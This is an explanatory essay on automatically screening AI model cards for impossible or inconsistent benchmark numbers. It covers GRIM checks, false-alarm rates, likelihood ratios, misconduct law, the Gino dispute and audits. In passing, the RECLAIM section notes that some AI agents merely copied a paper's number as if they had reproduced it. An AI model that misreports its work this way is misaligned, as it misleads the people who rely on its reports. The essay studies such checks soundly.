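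Bianchi and colleagues got a much better result in *To Err Is Human* (2025) with a checker based on GPT-5, which they used to count objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as errors in formulas, calculations and tables. Experts reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. By the checker's count, the average paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, contained 3.8 mistakes in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025.

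Much of the difference in precision probably comes from the scoring. On SPOT, a reported error counts as false unless it matches one on the list, even if it is a real mistake nobody had noticed before. Bianchi and colleagues' experts judged whether each reported error was real, and they counted minor slips. But reviewing only the errors a checker reports cannot show how many errors it missed.

RegCheck, by Cummins and colleagues, is narrower. It uses language models to help compare a study's registration with the published paper, a task that took COMPare's team up to seven hours per trial. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or main outcome. The software finds the relevant passages in both documents, and the user decides whether they differ. It could do the same for model cards only if developers published their evaluation plans.

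*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, for a related task: auditing AI agents' attempts to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. The model treated each agent's final report as unverified, traced each number to the run that produced it and, where necessary, recalculated results from saved outputs. Ordinary code limited the model's discretion. For instance, if the model recorded that an agent had merely copied the paper's number, the code set the score to zero.

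Three people also graded the 396 attempts that started, one grader per attempt, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's F1 against the human graders was 0.82 on whether the agent had reproduced the result. The auditor had confirmed 73 reproductions. If its precision and recall were equal, the graders agreed with about 60 of these and accepted about 13 others that it had rejected. Even if precision and recall differed, these figures imply that the auditor and graders disagreed on only 22 to 33 of the 396 attempts.

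That is good enough for a first pass, but the auditor could read logs and saved outputs, while a screener for model cards would have only what the developer published.

### What a screener would have to read

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, assembled a collection of scores that held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks in June 2026. They grouped these into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature from 93.9%.

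For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the collection contained results from both the developer and an outsider. On average, the outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' records included 0.0%. Developers may disclose that little, but an exact zero could also mean that the import software missed settings described elsewhere in a card. Criticising a particular developer therefore requires checking the original document.

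Only 1.8% of model–benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Reuel and colleagues report that scores diverged by more than a 5% threshold in 7.2% of those pairs, but in 94 of 181 groups of scores from different organisations (51.9%). The rates differ because about 900 pairs had results from several parties but there were only 181 groups of scores to compare, so most of the pairs apparently had no comparable scores. The second rate is a better measure of how often scores disagree when they can be compared.

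Even that rate includes some noise, because the threshold is the same for every benchmark. On a test with 30 questions, getting two more right or wrong moves the score by 6.7 percentage points.

The project's live site, also called *Evaluation Cards*, has since grown to 134,652 combinations. On the site, 78% of them have at least one undisclosed setting, and the divergence rate between parties is 21%. The site's measures are worded differently from the paper's, so we can't conclude that reporting has improved.

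McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for what a model card should contain on dangerous capabilities, with 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. For full credit, a developer has to give the number of items, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and details of the model version, prompts and tools. With that information, an outsider could run most of the checks for single percentages. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy it while describing a badly designed test.

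In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly for their unusual detail.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met for its best-documented test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
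| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Every report entirely failed the same seven criteria, including a full description of elicitation. All three reports covered versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind's gave confidence intervals, and it left out the human scores that OpenAI's and Anthropic's included.

The virology test also shows why a benchmark's name is not enough to identify a score. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Software that matched scores only by name would flag o3's 59% and 44% as a conflict and miss the more important point that the easier format had hidden o3's improvement over o1.

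Sometimes even the metric is missing. In *EvalCards*, a separate project with a similar name, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) tried to fill in a standard form from developers' published information. For one small Qwen model, they could not find the metric for six of the 11 capability scores.

### A pipeline for model cards

Several of the necessary parts exist, but there appears to be no published system that runs forensic checks on model cards automatically. A workable one might have five steps:

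1. **Extract** every printed number, along with its page and the exact words around it.
2. **Attach** the model, benchmark, metric, number of items, number of runs and settings, and leave unknown fields blank.
3. **Calculate** whether each number is possible, using GRIM for percentages, the standard-error formula for error bars and a tool such as mlscorecheck for linked classifier scores.
4. **Compare** each score with other reports of the same score, including earlier versions of the card.
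5. **Send** each failure to a person, together with the evidence and the assumptions behind the check.

Language models are most useful for the first two steps. Ordinary code should do the arithmetic because it gives the same answer every time and anyone can inspect it.

Reuel and colleagues' paper contains a convenient test case. It uses GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH-500, credited to Artificial Analysis, to illustrate how the system labels results. Later, it reports that GPT-5's scores on the benchmark range from 84.7% (from the website LLM Stats) to 98.9% (from Artificial Analysis). The comparison step would flag that the two scores credited to Artificial Analysis differ and that the higher one is outside the stated range.

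The arithmetic step would also check the scores against the number of problems in MATH-500, which is 500. A score of 99.4% means 497 correct answers, but a single run cannot produce 98.9% or 84.7%. A person would then look for ordinary explanations. Artificial Analysis may have averaged several runs or tested GPT-5 at more than one level of reasoning. MATH-500 is a subset of a larger benchmark called MATH, so the 84.7% may be a score on MATH. Two flags about the same few sentences could therefore easily turn out to involve no wrong score.

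Matching the names of models, metrics and benchmarks correctly is a large part of the work. Reuel and colleagues' software first looks for an exact match in a list of known names, then ignores differences in capitals and punctuation, then removes a few known suffixes. It keeps any name it still can't match and sends it to a person. In samples of 200 names of each kind, its accuracy was 98.3% for models, 86.7% for metrics and 77.4% for benchmarks. If the errors were independent and every name were equally common, all three labels would be right for about 66% of results. Common names are probably easier to match, so the real figure may be higher.

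Those three accuracy figures also fail GRIM, because no whole number out of 200 gives any of them. The largest sample up to 200 that could give 98.3% is 181, with three errors. Reuel and colleagues may have left out names they couldn't judge, or weighted the names in some way, and a screener would have been right to ask about this.

A matching error can look like a serious discrepancy. The collection lists two scores for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning: 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the scores may belong to different models.

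If a developer publishes a bar chart without value labels, software has to estimate each score from the bar's height. On a 500-item benchmark, an estimate even half a point off is useless for GRIM. The pipeline should mark such values as estimates and use them only to look for large conflicts.

When a model card omits the number of items in an evaluation, a language model may fill in this denominator from memory. For example, it might enter 500 for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified because the full benchmark has 500 tasks, although OpenAI used 477. This is worse than leaving the field blank, because the next step would use the guess as if it had been reported.

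A language model extracting results from a model card can also report a number that isn't in the card. Ordinary code can catch this by searching the card for the words the model quoted. This check helps less when the model copies a real number from the wrong row of a table. Repeating the extraction with a different language model may reveal some of these errors, though two models can misread a complicated table in the same way.

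### Most flags may be false alarms

Suppose the pipeline checks 10,000 numbers and 1% of them are wrong. If its sensitivity is 80%, it catches 80 of the 100 errors. If its specificity is 98%, it wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 correct numbers, which is 198. Only 80 of the 278 flags (29%) are real errors. At 15 minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 70 hours to check them all, and the pipeline would still have missed 20 errors.

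The result depends heavily on how common errors are and how often the pipeline raises a false alarm. With sensitivity fixed at 80%, the figures are:

| Share of numbers that are wrong | Specificity | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| 1% | 98% | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 10% | 98% | 800 | 180 | 82% |

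A specificity of 98% still allows some false alarms. Because the arithmetic is simple, these are more likely to come from wrong assumptions about the number of items or runs. A screener that assumed one run over 477 tasks would probably have raised five false alarms on OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified scores alone. The first improvement should therefore be to test each score under several plausible numbers of items and runs, and to flag it only if none fits. This would reduce false alarms but miss more errors.

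Requiring two checks to agree would also help. If both had the accuracy assumed above and their mistakes were independent, both would flag the same 64 real errors and about four correct numbers. In practice, both checks would often rely on the same extracted number, so a single extraction error could make both wrong.

A reviewer should first open the card and confirm that the flagged number is there, then look for an explanation in the footnotes, and then ask the developer. Publishing all 278 flags before taking these steps would repeat the PubPeer episode by raising about 200 unfounded queries.

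### Checking numbers is different from judging quality

In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman opposes a broader kind of automated screening. Hullman examined 23 recent papers that link research quality to signals a machine can detect, such as preregistration, successful replication and results that survive changes in the analysis. Hullman argues that none of these is a reliable general sign of good science. For example, a false result can replicate every time if test questions have leaked into a model's training data, and a real improvement can fail to replicate if the benchmark is too small.

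Hullman also expects authors to work towards whatever the software rewards and neglect things it can't measure, such as better theory. Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't solve this, because reviewers who are short of time tend to rely too much on the flags, and if the tool's designers can't say what a flag means, the average reviewer is unlikely to know.

Hullman distinguishes *integrity filtering* from *epistemic filtering*. Integrity filtering checks whether a piece of work is what its authors claim, for example by looking for fake citations or rerunning their code. Epistemic filtering tries to judge how valuable or credible the science is. Hullman considers current AI systems well suited to basic integrity checks and objects to treating them as measures of quality. Asking whether 98.3% can come from 200 names is an integrity check. The answer doesn't depend on what makes research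 good, and passing shows only that the reported number is possible.

This defence doesn't cover everything a screener might do. Ranking developers by how many STREAM criteria they meet would come much closer to what Hullman criticises, because readers could mistake thorough reporting for evidence that a model is safe. Reuel and colleagues saw a similar danger in their own completeness scores and decided not to award grades or pass marks.

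Even for a simple check, it is worth following Hullman's advice to write down what the signal means and how it could go wrong. This table adapts Hullman's template to a GRIM failure in a model card:

| Question | Answer for a GRIM failure |
|---|---|
| What is the signal? | No whole number of correct answers gives the printed percentage |
| What could it reveal? | A misprint, or an undisclosed detail such as omitted items |
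| What should the reviewer do? | Ask for the number of items and runs |
| What does it assume? | Right-or-wrong items, a known denominator and known rounding |
| How might readers misinterpret it? | As evidence of fabrication |
| How might developers adapt? | By printing fewer decimals or leaving out the number of items |

The last row is the most worrying because a developer could avoid flags by disclosing less. A screener should therefore label each number as consistent, inconsistent or uncheckable. If it reported only the inconsistent ones, a card with no denominators would look better than a detailed card with one typing error.

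## How much a statistical anomaly proves

If a reviewer confirms that a flagged number is in the card and finds no explanation in the footnotes, the anomaly might support four claims: that the number is wrong, that the error favours the developer, that somebody made the error deliberately, and that the card's safety conclusion is false. Each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it.

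Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help with a dangerous task. Its report says it asked the model 200 questions once each, marked each answer right or wrong, and got a score of 41.3%, below its 50% threshold for concern. The score fails GRIM, because 82 correct answers give 41.0% and 83 give 41.5%. So either the score or the stated number of questions is wrong, unless the developer rounded in some unusual way.

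We can't tell whom the error favours without the correct number. The developer may have mistyped 41.5%, which would hardly matter. Or it may have scored only 150 questions, since 62 out of 150 is 41.3%. In that case, the score over all 200 could be from 31% to 56%, depending on the 50 missing answers.

Whether the error was deliberate depends on who left out those 50 questions, when and why. A server may have crashed before anyone saw the answers, or an employee may have removed the questions after seeing them. The percentage can't show which happened, though logs, messages and drafts could. A GRIM failure may be evidence against careful fabrication, because an employee who wants a lower score can subtract some correct answers and recalculate the percentage, which will then pass. If half of accidental errors fail GRIM but a tenth of invented scores do, a failure divides the odds of invention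 over accident by five.

The safety conclusion could be true even if the developer removed the questions on purpose. To reach 50%, the model would have had to answer at least 38 of the 50 missing questions correctly. The conclusion could also be false even if the 41.3% score is accurate, for example if the developer did too little to elicit the model's full ability.

### The likelihood ratio

How far should a GRIM failure move us towards believing that a score is wrong? The answer depends on how often wrong scores fail compared with correct ones:

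odds after = odds before × P(failure | misreported) / P(failure | correct)

The likelihood ratio is the share of misreported scores that fail a check divided by the share of correct scores that fail it. Suppose half of misreported scores fail, which is about right for random errors on a benchmark of 500 items, and 30% of correct scores fail because developers average several runs without saying so. The ratio is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, so failures are only 1.7 times as common among misreported scores as among correct ones.

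Now suppose the card states that the developer made one run over a fixed set of items. Few correct scores should fail in that case, perhaps 1% because of unusual rounding or a mistake by the analyst. The ratio rises to 50. All these rates are illustrative, but the contrast between the two cases is large:

| Chance that the score was wrong before the check | After a failure, runs undisclosed | After a failure, runs and items disclosed |
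|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 34% |
| 5% | 8% | 72% |
| 20% | 29% | 93% |

A more sensitive test would not fix the problem of undisclosed averaging. On a 500-item benchmark, about half of all averaged scores are impossible for a single run, so if 30% of correct scores fail the test, about 60% of correct scores are averages. On a 30-item benchmark, nearly all misreported scores would fail, but so would most averages, and a misreported score would still be only about 1.7 times as likely to fail as a correct one. With full disclosure, using the smaller benchmark would raise that ratio from 50 to 97.

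The weight a failure deserves therefore depends on disclosure. Disclosure also makes a pass more informative, but by less. With the same rates for 500 items, a pass multiplies the odds of misreporting by 0.71 without disclosure and by 0.51 with it.

### Three ways to overstate the evidence

People can easily mistake a small p-value for the probability of innocence. Suppose a variance test flags one in 1,000 honest cards and half of all cards with invented results. If one card in 1,000 contains invented results, the probability that a flagged card does is 33%, not the 99.9% that the test's low false-positive rate might suggest. A flag is very strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 500, but the odds before the test were only 1 to 999.

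A p-value also tests only one innocent explanation, namely chance under the analyst's assumptions. Fisher's tiny probability for Mendel's data made luck implausible but did not rule out unconscious bias. In Carlisle's test of clinical trials, correlated variables can make the groups in an honest trial look too similar.

Another mistake is to search a long card for a single oddity. If 1% of correct scores fail a check and an analyst tests 300 of them, the chance of at least one failure is 95%. That failure shouldn't count against the whole card, though it may still be worth asking about the score. Analysts should report how many numbers they tested and compare the failures with the number expected by chance. Three failures out of 300 would be ordinary, but 12 or more would occur only about six times in 100,000 if the failures were independent.

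Anomalies in the same report often aren't independent. Five of OpenAI's seven SWE-bench Verified scores in the GPT-5 announcement could not have come from a single run over 477 tasks. Multiplying a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 for each of the five would give about 13. But a single undisclosed decision to average two runs would explain all five more naturally than five separate mistakes. An analyst should multiply likelihood ratios only if each anomaly would still be about as surprising once the cause of the others was known.

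### What a finding of misconduct requires

US rules for research supported by the Public Health Service, published in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, set three conditions for a finding of misconduct. There must be a "significant departure from accepted practices of the relevant research community". The researcher must have acted "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly". The institution must prove the allegation "by a preponderance of the evidence", meaning it is more likely true than not.

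The definition of misconduct excludes honest error and differences of opinion. The Office of Research Integrity's *State of Mind Guidance* (2026) adds that a departure from accepted practice is not enough to establish recklessness. The researcher must have known about a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and been indifferent to it.

In the table above, a disclosed GRIM failure raises a 5% suspicion to 72%. An institution that accepted those illustrative rates could conclude that the score was probably wrong, but it would have learned almost nothing about anyone's state of mind. Investigators usually need records to establish that. The federal rules treat it as evidence of misconduct if researchers knowingly destroy relevant records after hearing of an allegation, or claim to have such records but refuse to provide them.

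These rules cover only research with Public Health Service support, so they normally won't apply to a company's report on its own model. Outside critics can still usefully borrow the distinction between an incorrect result and misconduct.

### A prediction checked against the original file

In 2021 Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, who invented p-curve and write the blog Data Colada, told Harvard Business School that they suspected fraud in four papers co-authored by Francesca Gino, a professor there. One of the papers, from 2020, included a study in which 599 people each wrote about their hopes, their duties or the previous day, then rated on seven items how dirty, inauthentic or otherwise impure a networking event made them feel.

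In the data Gino had posted online, suspiciously few people in the duties group answered 1 to every item, and suspiciously many answered all 2s or all 3s. In the hopes group, too many people answered all 1s. Some ratings also clashed with participants' own descriptions of the event. Data Colada suspected that somebody had raised low ratings in the duties group and lowered high ones in the hopes group.

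Harvard's investigators later compared the posted file with the one in Gino's account on the survey platform. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, used their report to test the prediction. The impurity ratings of 104 participants differed between the files:

| Group | Ratings on the survey platform | Ratings in the posted file | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
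| Duties | All 1s | All 2s | 58 |
| Duties | All 1s | All 3s | 18 |
| Duties | Various | Higher | 12 |
| Hopes | High | Very low | 16 |

The predicted effect appeared only in the posted file. Comparing the files established that they differed and that the differences favoured the paper's hypothesis, but it did not by itself show who had made the changes.

Gino denies altering data. She suggested that someone with access to her account might have changed the platform's file, or a research assistant might have made honest errors while cleaning the data. Simmons replies that the platform's ratings fit what the participants wrote, while the posted ratings in the changed rows tend to contradict it. That is a strong argument that no one tampered with the platform's file, though he was a defendant in Gino's lawsuit when he made it. Gino also disputes the computer evidence. Chavez and Devine Guzmán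 (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, quote her as saying that Harvard's finding on a 2020 study relied on a timeline of files that Harvard's own forensic expert disagreed with.

An anomaly can instead lead to a false alarm, as in the "Smell of Sex" dispute, where a critic used the wrong denominator. The critique appeared in 2020 and the authors' reply in 2022. Asking about the scoring might have resolved that part of the dispute much sooner.

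*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* recommends stating the assumptions with the result, for example by calling an average "GRIM-inconsistent if the variable was integer-scored and N is correct". It also warns about missing zeros. The average of sixteen whole-number ratings can round to 3.4 but not to 3.40, so the analyst has to know whether the authors dropped a final zero. Analysts checking benchmark scores need to know this too.

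### Gino's lawsuit against her critics

In August 2023 Gino sued Harvard, the dean of its business school and the three bloggers for $25 million. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *She Sued the Sleuths Who Found Fraud in Her Data* (2024), journals had retracted all four papers by the time of the first major ruling, and a fundraiser for the bloggers' legal defence had raised more than $378,000.

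Judge Myong Joun dismissed every claim against the bloggers in September 2024. He treated Gino as a public figure and explained that a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth (quoted in Byrne, 2024, *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino’s Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada*).

How the bloggers presented their evidence also protected them. Slashdot's *Court Clears Researchers of Defamation for Identifying Manipulated Data* reports that the court saw the material they sent to Harvard as their own interpretation of the facts. The judge cited a precedent that scientists should resolve their disputes through research, not lawsuits. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023) explains that the organization had urged the court to apply the rule that opinions are protected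 when speakers share the facts behind them.

Gino later dropped the bloggers from her complaint. They asked the judge to penalise her and her former lawyers for bringing a frivolous case. The judge called the claims "weak" but refused the request, according to Poets&Quants' *Francesca Gino Wins a Round in Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (2025).

On 2 November 2026, Judge Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's remaining claims, which averted a trial planned for December. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that Joun stressed he had not decided whether Gino committed misconduct. Later that month, Gino asked him to reconsider her contract claim.

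As of 30 November 2026, the court had not entered a final judgment. Harvard's defamation counterclaim was still pending. In it, Harvard alleges that Gino submitted a falsified, backdated data set during the dispute. Poets&Quants (2025) reports that she denies this. The court had also not ruled on Harvard's request for sanctions over the alleged destruction of evidence.

Judging by the 2024 ruling, an outside analyst who finds an odd number in a model card is safer publishing the number, the calculation and the assumptions than announcing that the company faked its results. But this is one trial court's ruling, and it took the bloggers 13 months to get it.

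### What the law requires of AI developers

Rules on AI developers' statements differ from the research-misconduct rules in what they cover and in how much regulators must prove about intent.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most capable models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, or about how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their own safety frameworks. The law exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

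In the invented card, a misprint of 41.3% for 41.5% would probably not be material. Leaving out 50 questions that would have taken the model past the threshold might well be material, and the company's records would then matter in deciding whether it had acted in good faith. An inflated programming score would normally fall outside this part of the law because it does not measure catastrophic risk.

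New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will let the state's attorney general sue large developers over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models for intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since August 2026. A wrong score in a public model card would not trigger this provision, but repeating it in an answer to the Commission could.

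The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices misleading commercial claims. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose text in independent testing. Its order requires Workado to have "competent and reliable evidence" for future claims about how well such products work. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories, but the investigation does not establish that any of them misreported a result.

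| Rule | What has to be false or misleading | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| US research-misconduct rules | Research data or results | Intentional, knowing or reckless |
| California's SB 53 | A material statement about catastrophic risk or its management | None stated, but reasonable good-faith statements are exempt |
| EU AI Act | Information supplied at the Commission's request | Intentional or negligent |
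| FTC's rules on deception | A material claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers | None |

No public enforcement action against an AI developer appears to have relied on an impossible percentage, an implausible variance or a similar anomaly. The Workado case came closest, but its key evidence was a new test of the product, and the 98% figure was not arithmetically odd.

### Proportionate responses

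An analyst who finds an anomaly should normally start by asking the developer about it. The message should identify the version of the card, quote the number, show the calculation and list the assumptions. If the developer has not disclosed the runs and the likelihood ratio is only 1.7, a public accusation would be unreasonable, but a short question takes both sides little effort.

If the developer confirms a mistake, it should publish a correction that gives the old number, the new number, the date and the reason, as Anthropic did when it lowered its BrowseComp scores. If the mistake affects a safety conclusion, the developer should also say whether the conclusion still holds.

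When the answer doesn't explain the anomaly, the analyst can ask for item-level results. For the invented card, a list of 200 question numbers marked right, wrong or missing would show whether the developer had omitted 50 questions. The developer could share this list without publishing the dangerous questions. The analyst's response should also depend on the stakes. An 8% chance that a programming score is wrong justifies an email, but the same chance of error in a danger test score close to the threshold could justify checking the item-level results before the model's release.

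A list prepared by the developer may be wrong or doctored, so serious doubts call for an outside audit with access to the original logs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose regular audits of the leading AI companies, with secure access to models, internal records and staff. Companies would have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but not undue influence over the conclusions. Auditors could publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

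Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more heavily on information from the company at the lower levels, and can rule out "materially significant deception" only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which they equate with current best practice, as a baseline. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach the second soon, and consider the top two not yet feasible.

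An audit at the levels now available could find a misprint, an undisclosed average or a batch of missing questions if the company's records were genuine. It would be less reliable if the company had falsified its logs, though rerunning a random sample of the test would help in that case.

Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business from it. They acknowledge a related conflict of interest, since an auditor may be reluctant to criticise the company that pays it. They call for auditors to disclose financial relationships and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.
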